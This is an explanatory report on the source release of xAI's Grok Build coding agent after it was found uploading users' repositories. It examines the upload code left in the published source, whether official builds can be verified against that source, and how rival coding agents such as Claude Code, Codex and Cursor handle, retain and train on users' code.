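xAI chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, including in commercial products, as long as they keep the legal notices and mark the files they changed. It doesn't include the product's name. The developers of *Medley*, a community version that works with several companies' models, point out that they have no trademark rights to "Grok" or "Grok Build".

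The licence also gives outsiders no influence over xAI's version. Schmalbach's *Grok Build Is Open Source, but xAI Won’t Take Your Patches* reports that the company's policy is to develop the program internally and refuse unsolicited patches. A developer who found a fault in the upload code could fix their own copy, but other users would get the fix only if xAI made a similar change or someone maintained a separate version. This policy fits poorly with the company's post on X, quoted by Huxiu, that open source would let anyone take part in building the harness.

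People began making separate versions of the code, called forks, and within hours a Hacker News user had listed eight projects based on it. The developer of one, gork-build, had removed xAI's telemetry and blocked automatic updates from the company. By September 10, SpaceXAI's GitHub page showed 5,018 forks, but making one takes a single click and most people never touch theirs again. Keeping a fork current takes work, as Schmalbach notes, because its maintainer has to reconcile their changes with each new copy of the code from xAI.

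The release covers the program on the user's machine. SpaceXAI lists its parts as the loop that assembles the context and carries out the model's requests, the tools for reading and editing files, the terminal interface, and the extension system. The model and the code that runs on the company's servers remain private. The published source can therefore show what the program sends to the storage channel, but not what xAI's server does with the data, how long the company keeps it, or how the server selects the settings it sends to each account.

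Users who compile the program and connect it to a model running on their own computer do not need to send their code to xAI.

### The size and state of the code

Grok Build is written in Rust, and Willison counted 844,530 lines of code, excluding blank lines and comments. About 3 percent appeared to be copied whole from other projects. OpenAI's Codex has 950,933 lines by the same method. Some of Grok Build's tools for editing and searching files are adapted from those in Codex and OpenCode, another open source agent, as xAI acknowledges in a notices file. The release also includes the system prompt, the standing instructions the program gives the model.

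The repository had a single commit when Willison looked at it. The full history could have shown readers when the uploader was added and perhaps why, which are two of the main open questions about the affair. xAI may have had ordinary reasons for leaving the history out, since old commits can contain passwords and unrelated private work.

xAI develops the program in a monorepo, a large private repository that holds many of a company's projects together. The README file, which xAI wrote as the introduction to the public code, explains that the company copies the code from there periodically. Readers see a series of snapshots and can compare one with the next, but the discussion and the intermediate steps stay private.

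Elliot Arledge, an engineer whose findings Gergely quotes, tried to run the first snapshot's automated tests and got more than 190 errors before any test could start. The errors all occurred because some tests relied on helper code in other parts of the codebase that was marked as test-only, so that the compiler would leave it out of the finished program. Cargo, Rust's standard build tool, includes such code only in the part it is currently testing, so the helpers were missing. Bazel, a build tool that large companies often use, allows tests to rely on helpers from other parts of the codebase.

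Arledge made the helpers available and ran the tests again. This time 24,663 passed and 28 failed. The failures came from existing bugs that the broken build had hidden. For instance, some tests read the user's real settings for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so their results depended on whose computer they ran on.

Arledge asked whether anyone at xAI had tried to run the repository before publishing it. The errors affected the tests but not necessarily the program, which other people compiled without waiting for Arledge's repairs; gork-build was on the list of forks within hours. The errors are therefore evidence that xAI packaged the code hastily, but they are weak evidence about its quality or security. They also suggest that xAI builds Grok Build with Bazel, although the README gives outsiders instructions for Cargo.

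### What remained of the upload code

Willison described what he found as "remnants" of the uploader. gcs.rs still contained code for sending data to a Google Cloud Storage bucket. In trace.rs, the function that had uploaded session archives now returned a fixed error, "session_state_upload_unavailable".

Both files were in a folder called xai-grok-shell/src/upload. cereblab had found the same folder and file names in the text of the closed program, version 0.2.93. The match is good evidence that xAI published a descendant of the real program rather than code written for show.

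Other accounts claimed more than Willison's. Huxiu, reprinting an article from the Chinese edition of the technology site InfoQ, reported that the upload code was still there and that xAI could in theory turn it back on without updating the program. Gergely also wrote that the code stayed in later updates. In October, The Stochastic Parrot searched a newer copy of the source for "git bundle" and for disable_codebase_upload, the setting that had blocked repository uploads, and found neither.

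These accounts mostly concern different versions:

| Version | Who examined it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2.93, the closed program | cereblab | Working uploads of repositories and session archives |
| 0.2.99, the closed program | An analyst cited by The Hacker News | Upload code still present, held back by a server flag |
| Commit b189869, source published July 15 | Willison | Google Cloud upload code present; session archive function returns a fixed error |
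| Commit 2bdd1d6, source checked October 4 | The Stochastic Parrot | The same fixed error; no match for "git bundle" or disable_codebase_upload |

Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Website* (2026) records that xAI's list of changes dated versions 0.2.99 to 0.2.101 to July 12 and 13, before the source was published. Yet the public source was labelled 0.1.220-alpha.4, which looks much older, until xAI changed the label to 0.2.101 on July 16, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 8adf9013a092* (2026). The other changes that day were small, such as clearer build instructions and a reorganised settings screen, so the old label was probably just out of date and Willison was probably reading something close to 0.2.101.

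Gergely's statement is about the closed program, where it agrees with the analysis of 0.2.99. Huxiu's is harder to reconcile with the source. The article gives two explanations for why the uploads were off, a fixed error in its summary and a server flag in its main text, and these have different consequences. In outline, and leaving out the user's own settings, the two arrangements for session archives look like this:

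```
Controlled by the server:
    if trace_upload_enabled is true:
        upload the session archive

Fixed error:
    return "session_state_upload_unavailable"
```

With the first, xAI can restart the uploads by changing one value on its server. With the second, that value has no effect because the function always returns the error. To restore the upload, xAI would have to change the code and get users to install a new version, though automatic updates make that fairly easy. So Huxiu's warning was right about version 0.2.93 and presumably 0.2.99, but wrong about the session archives in the published source.

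The description of the remaining code as disabled may still have been correct for repository uploads. The function that Willison examined handled session archives, and he did not report tracing the separate code that packed and sent whole projects. Nobody has published a full trace of that code in the July 15 source. The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach* also described the remaining code as disabled, but added no analysis.

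The October search is the only published evidence about how the source code handles repositories, and the result for "git bundle" is the weaker of its two. A program can create a git bundle by passing "git", "bundle" and "create" to the operating system as separate pieces of text, which a search for the phrase "git bundle" would miss. The search would also miss an uploader that packed the project into an ordinary compressed archive, as version 0.2.93 apparently did in some sessions.

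The missing setting is better evidence. A program normally has to contain a setting's name to read it, so the source that The Stochastic Parrot searched probably had no switch called disable_codebase_upload. Most likely, xAI had removed the repository uploader and no longer needed a switch for it. But a machine-run website did only a simple search, and a person who knows Rust could answer the question much more firmly by listing every place where the program sends data and working backwards to see what it sends.

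Some people added `disable_codebase_upload = true` to their configuration file in July. That line would probably do nothing in a program built from the October source. Leaving it there is harmless, but it is no longer a reason to be confident that codebase uploads are disabled.

### Later changes to the upload code

The August 15 copy updated the public source to version 1.0.4 with dozens of changes. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src d6a22a1aed70* (2026) lists none that affected uploads.

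According to Tech Dev Notes, version 1.0.20, released on September 4, makes Grok Build wait before closing so that it can finish sending its traces when someone runs it for a single task from a script. It allows at least about 150 seconds, enough for one upload attempt. In ordinary interactive use, waiting for uploads is optional and off by default.

The September release allowed two and a half minutes for trace uploads, which is hard to reconcile with the public code, where the function for session archives still returned an error a month later. Perhaps traces and session archives had become separate, and xAI had kept the first and retired the second. Or the public code may contain a stand-in for a function that works in the program xAI distributes. Companies often replace internal components this way when they publish code, usually because the components depend on private systems. Arledge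 noticed a related oddity in about 20 of the project's build files, which declared an option called default-bazel that had no effect in the public copy.

If the stand-in explanation is right, the program most people run lacks the fixed error, which is the most reassuring thing in the published code. That would not mean xAI had resumed collecting repositories. Anyone could easily do a partial check by extracting the readable text from a current version, as cereblab did with 0.2.93, and searching it for the bucket's name and the uploader's file names. No one seems to have published the result of such a check.

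Releasebot's *Grok Build Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists no change to repository uploads in xAI's notes for versions 1.0.62 to 1.0.77, which run from October 16 to November 5. The closest entry is in version 1.0.65, where setting DISABLE_TELEMETRY to any value, even "false", turns telemetry off. This favors privacy, since a user who misunderstands the setting sends less data. The lack of an entry on repository uploads is weak evidence that they did not change, because xAI had not announced the original uploader in its release notes either.

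### Whether the download matches the source

Most users install a version of Grok Build that xAI has already compiled, and compiled code is hard for a person to read. The published source shows how that version works only if xAI compiled it from the same source.

Software makers can use a reproducible build to show that a program was built from its published source. They publish the exact source, tools and instructions. An outsider who uses them gets a program identical to the official one in every byte, and can confirm the match by comparing the two hashes.

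xAI has done some of the groundwork. xAI's README names a file that fixes the version of the Rust compiler, and the build downloads specific versions of some other tools. But the README has no instructions for reproducing the official program and describes no way to compare it with the source. If xAI does use Bazel internally, someone who follows the README and uses Cargo will probably get different bytes even from identical source. A mismatch would then prove nothing. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reproduced an official release, and it is unknown whether anyone outside the company could.

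A weaker check uses commit identifiers. Each public snapshot includes a file called SOURCE_REV, which gives the identifier of the monorepo commit it came from. The closed program appears to carry a similar identifier. When cereblab checked the version of its copy, the program printed "f00f96316d4b" after the version number, 0.2.93. If that is an abbreviated monorepo commit, as its form suggests, users could compare the identifier in their own program with the one in SOURCE_REV. A match would show that xAI labels both as the same revision. It would not prove that the labels are accurate or that xAI had published everything in that revision, but an employee or auditor with access to the monorepo could expose a false label.

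The public source begins after the uploads had stopped, so it cannot answer questions about earlier code. If the same identifier, f00f96316d4b, is a monorepo commit, xAI knows exactly which code went into the version that cereblab tested and could publish it. Outsiders could then compare that code with cereblab's captures.

Gergely argues that secret uploading would be visible in an open source program such as Codex. This is true if people build the program from the source and somebody reads the code. Few users will read more than 800,000 lines, although AI has made the job much easier. Willison had Claude Code download the repository and help him navigate it, and he published his notes within hours of the release. If Grok Build had been open source in June, someone might well have noticed a component called xai-data-collector.

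A network capture is still the better test of the program that xAI distributes, because it records what that program sends whether or not the published source matches it. However, each capture covers only one account, one version and one set of server settings. The source shows which settings could change the result, so a tester knows what to try.

Developers who would rather not depend on the match can compile the program themselves, but they also need to prevent automatic updates from replacing their copy with xAI's. The GROK_DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER setting does this, though according to Tech Dev Notes' summary of the July 16 documentation, values such as "0" or "false" count as leaving it unset. In at least one mode, the program also skips background updates unless it is running from xAI's standard installation folder. With automatic updates off, a self-compiled copy changes only when its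 owner updates it, so the owner also has to watch for security fixes.

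## What other coding agents send to their makers

No published test has shown another major coding agent uploading whole repositories, as Grok Build did. But the tests are few and fairly narrow, and they cover only what leaves the machine. Outsiders have to rely on each company's terms to learn how long it keeps the code and whether it uses it for training.

### Two comparisons with rival tools

cereblab also tested Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle, The Hacker News reported. Gemini sent none in an idle test, but a usage limit cut short its run on a realistic task. The idle result is still worth something, because Grok Build had uploaded a repository after a prompt that asked only for the word "OK". It can't rule out an upload that starts once the agent has edited a file.

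Gergely wrote that the major competitors "have never violated user trust this way". A test of a few versions can't prove that, though nobody has produced a counterexample.

On October 4, The Stochastic Parrot published a second comparison, of Claude Code 2.1.270, Codex CLI 0.147.0 and Gemini CLI 0.55.1. It ran each program three times, with canaries planted in four places, and searched the requests for the canaries and for the signature of a git bundle. It found neither in any of the nine runs.

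The only large request outside the model traffic came from Codex, which sent about 400 KB of usage metrics to an OpenAI address. It contained metric names and no file contents. The request was more than twice the size of the bundle that exposed Grok Build in the "OK" test, so a tester who looked only at sizes could have wrongly concluded that Codex was uploading files.

The machine-run site used Claude Opus 5, made by the same company as Claude Code, as its judge. A search for fixed strings leaves little room for favouritism, but a person should repeat the test. The article limits its claims to one prompt on one machine with default settings.

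### What a clean result can miss

Git compresses the files it packs, so a text search normally won't find a canary inside a bundle until someone unpacks it. The bundle itself is easier to spot because it opens with a line of plain text such as "# v2 git bundle". A compressed archive has no such line, so if a rival tool sent something like Grok Build's after_codebase.tar.gz, searches for the canary and for the bundle's opening line would both miss it unless the tester unpacked the request first.

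The size of the request might still expose the archive, but only if the test project is big enough. An archive of a few small files would be hard to notice because ordinary requests are already large. In *What Codex Actually Sends to the Model*, 0xkato started Codex CLI 0.145.0 in an empty repository and measured its first request at about 9,435 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Descriptions of the agent's tools alone took up 16,741 characters. A tester needs this kind of baseline, or a project full of random data like the one cereblab used, before drawing conclusions from size.

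Three runs are also too few to detect an upload that happens only sometimes. Suppose a company collected a random tenth of sessions. The chance that three runs would all miss it is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 73 percent. The nine runs can't be pooled to improve the odds, because they were of three different programs. If the company selected accounts instead of sessions, more runs on the same account wouldn't help at all. This is a realistic worry, since xAI could turn Grok Build's uploads on and off from its server.

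A tester can also miss uploads by looking in the wrong place. Early on, cereblab watched a single process while another one sent them. A proxy can miss traffic too, because a program can ignore the computer's proxy settings and connect directly. Comparing the proxy's log with all the traffic leaving the machine would reveal any that bypassed the proxy.

Chaser Systems' *What data do coding agents send and where to* covered seven agents and, where possible, ran each with telemetry refused, with telemetry allowed, and with telemetry allowed but its addresses blocked. Unlike the default-settings test, comparing these runs can show whether opting out changes the traffic and whether an agent sends data by another route when its telemetry addresses are blocked. One of the prompts asked the agent to list the contents of a cloud credentials file outside the project. The graphs count requests and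 data by destination, but don't show what was sent.

The seven agents included Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which neither of the other comparisons covered. One reader of cereblab's analysis had asked for a test of Cursor. Such a test would be particularly useful because Cursor sends a project's code to its servers in bulk, as its documentation describes.

### How Cursor searches a codebase without keeping it

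Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. Its search can find code by meaning, so a developer can ask about failed payments and get the right function even if it doesn't contain the word "failed". This requires an index of the whole project. According to Cursor's own pages, the code goes to Cursor's server, which builds the index and then discards the text. This contradicts Gergely's description of the index as built on the user's machine.

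According to Cursor's *安全*, a Chinese copy of its security page, Cursor computes a hash of each file when a developer opens a folder, leaving out those listed in .gitignore or .cursorignore. It arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each folder's hash is computed from the hashes of everything inside it. If the top hash on the laptop differs from the one on the server, Cursor follows the mismatches down the tree to the files that changed and uploads only those. It repeats the check every ten minutes, or every five according to Cursor's *Semantic & agentic search*.

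The server splits each file into chunks, such as single functions, and turns each chunk into an embedding, the list of numbers used for the search. Real embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers or more. With two invented numbers for each chunk, a small web shop's index might look like this, if the question "Where do we handle failed payments?" has the embedding (0.8, 0.2):

| Chunk | What the code does | Embedding | Distance from the question |
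|---|---|---|---|
| checkout.py, lines 40–62 | Handles a declined card | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.14 |
| receipts.py, lines 5–30 | Emails a receipt | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.36 |
| footer.html, lines 1–18 | Draws the page footer | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.99 |

The first distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14, the smallest of the three, so the server picks checkout.py. The server has kept only the embedding, the line numbers and a scrambled version of the file's path, not the file's text, so it returns the path and line numbers to the laptop. Cursor then reads lines 40 to 62 from the laptop's disk and sends them to the server again so that the model can answer. The code has now left the machine twice, even though Cursor did not keep it in the index.

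Cursor can skip some indexing for teams by reusing a colleague's index for a new team member. This works because colleagues' copies of a codebase are 92 percent identical on average, according to The Decoder's *Cursor slashes codebase indexing from four hours to 21 seconds*.

Cursor's pages describe several kinds of data that leave the machine. The right-hand column assumes that the user has turned on Privacy Mode, a free setting that limits storage and training:

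| What leaves the machine | When | What Cursor keeps in Privacy Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Text of new and changed files | During indexing | Embeddings, line numbers and scrambled paths |
| Commit identifiers and scrambled file names | When indexing a Git repository | Both |
| The prompt, recent files and relevant snippets | With requests to the model | Temporary encrypted copies of files; possibly prompts that trigger abuse checks |
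| A copy of the repository | Only with Cloud Agents, which run on Cursor's machines | An encrypted copy until the agent finishes |

Cursor does not index commit messages, file contents from old commits, or the differences between versions. Its index would therefore leave out a password deleted from config.py two years ago, whereas a git bundle would include it. If the password were still in config.py, Cursor would send it to the server with the rest of the file, unless the developer had told Cursor to ignore the file.

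Cursor is less consistent about whether someone could turn the embeddings back into code. Its *Privacy and Data Governance* says this is impossible, but the security page says that researchers have reversed embeddings in some cases, and that an intruder in Cursor's database could learn something about the indexed code. The security page is more believable. It reminded Willison (2025) of a paper called *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. Cursor also acknowledges that the scrambled paths reveal part of the folder structure.

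Indexing is on by default, so Cursor also uploads a lot of code that the user never explicitly sent. Unlike xAI, Cursor documents the upload, lets users turn it off in the settings, and deletes an index after six weeks without use. It also names the server address used for indexing, so a company's network administrator can monitor the traffic. Cursor warns that repeated uploads after failed attempts may inflate that traffic.

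### How long the companies keep code and whether they train on it

A tool that sends little code may still keep it for a long time. Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?*, a blog post from a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, compared the main tools' documentation as of July 15. For individual subscribers, its findings and Cursor's own terms come to roughly this:

| Tool | What it sends | How long the company keeps it | Training |
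|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | What the task needs | 30 days with training off; up to five years, de-identified, with it on | The user chooses at setup |
| Codex | What the task needs | Abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts and replies; Arize gives no period | Allowed unless the user opts out |
| GitHub Copilot | What the task needs | Arize gives no period | Allowed since April 24 unless the user opts out |
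| Cursor, Privacy Mode on | What the task needs, plus the project for indexing | The index, until six weeks without use | No |
| Cursor, Privacy Mode off | The same | Cursor may store code and prompts; no period given | Allowed |

Arize's comparison leaves out Gemini CLI's terms. Arize judged from documentation that Copilot sends only what the task needs, which is weaker evidence than the network evidence for Claude Code and Codex.

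A Claude Code user who allows training may send Anthropic only a few files, but Anthropic can keep them for five years. A Cursor user in Privacy Mode sends nearly the whole project, but Cursor discards the text within moments. Which is better depends on what the developer wants to protect, because any transmission puts a live password at risk, while the five-year retention probably matters more for a trade secret. De-identification helps less with code than with chat, because a source file can contain a working key or the name of the company that owns it.

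Sources differ on whether Claude's users really choose to allow training on their data. Arize lists the choice as part of setup, but the University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026) describes training as the default, with five-year retention for people who don't notice the change. Both could be right if the setup screen has "yes" already selected. The same roundup cites Stanford researchers who found that nearly all leading AI developers train on users' conversations by default, so xAI's opt-out was ordinary in that respect.

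Businesses can usually get better terms. GitHub's contracts exclude Business and Enterprise customers' data from training. Anthropic grants zero data retention to organisations that request it, and OpenAI does so after an approval process, though some of its services don't qualify. Zero retention still has exceptions for suspected misuse. Arize found that Anthropic keeps flagged content for two years and the scores from its automated checks for seven.

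Data retention can also depend on the model. Axios reported that Anthropic's 30-day retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied despite ZDR agreements, so a company that had approved Claude Code because of such an agreement had to check again when its developers switched models. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says that Cursor labels models without ZDR or makes an administrator approve them first. It also says that requests pass through Cursor's servers even when a developer pays for the model with their own API key, so at least two companies may handle the code.

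Cursor is also unusually clear about deletion. It promises to remove a user's data, including backups, within 30 days of the user closing their account. It says it won't immediately retrain models already trained on the data, but it promises to leave the data out of later ones.

These terms change often. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* (2026) records that Cursor revised its data-use page on September 3, adding Meta to the outside providers whose retention policies users should check. The list of companies that receive code from Cursor may also have changed. OpenAI gave notice in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), dated August 28, that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed November 12 as the last day. It said it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms.

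xAI made its own comparison in July, when it announced that it had ended default retention. In the statement Gergely quotes, the company claimed that Grok Build now "goes beyond other major coding products to protect user privacy". On paper, keeping nothing by default is better than keeping it for 30 days. Cursor offered similar protection to anyone who turned on Privacy Mode, however, and more than half of its users had done so.
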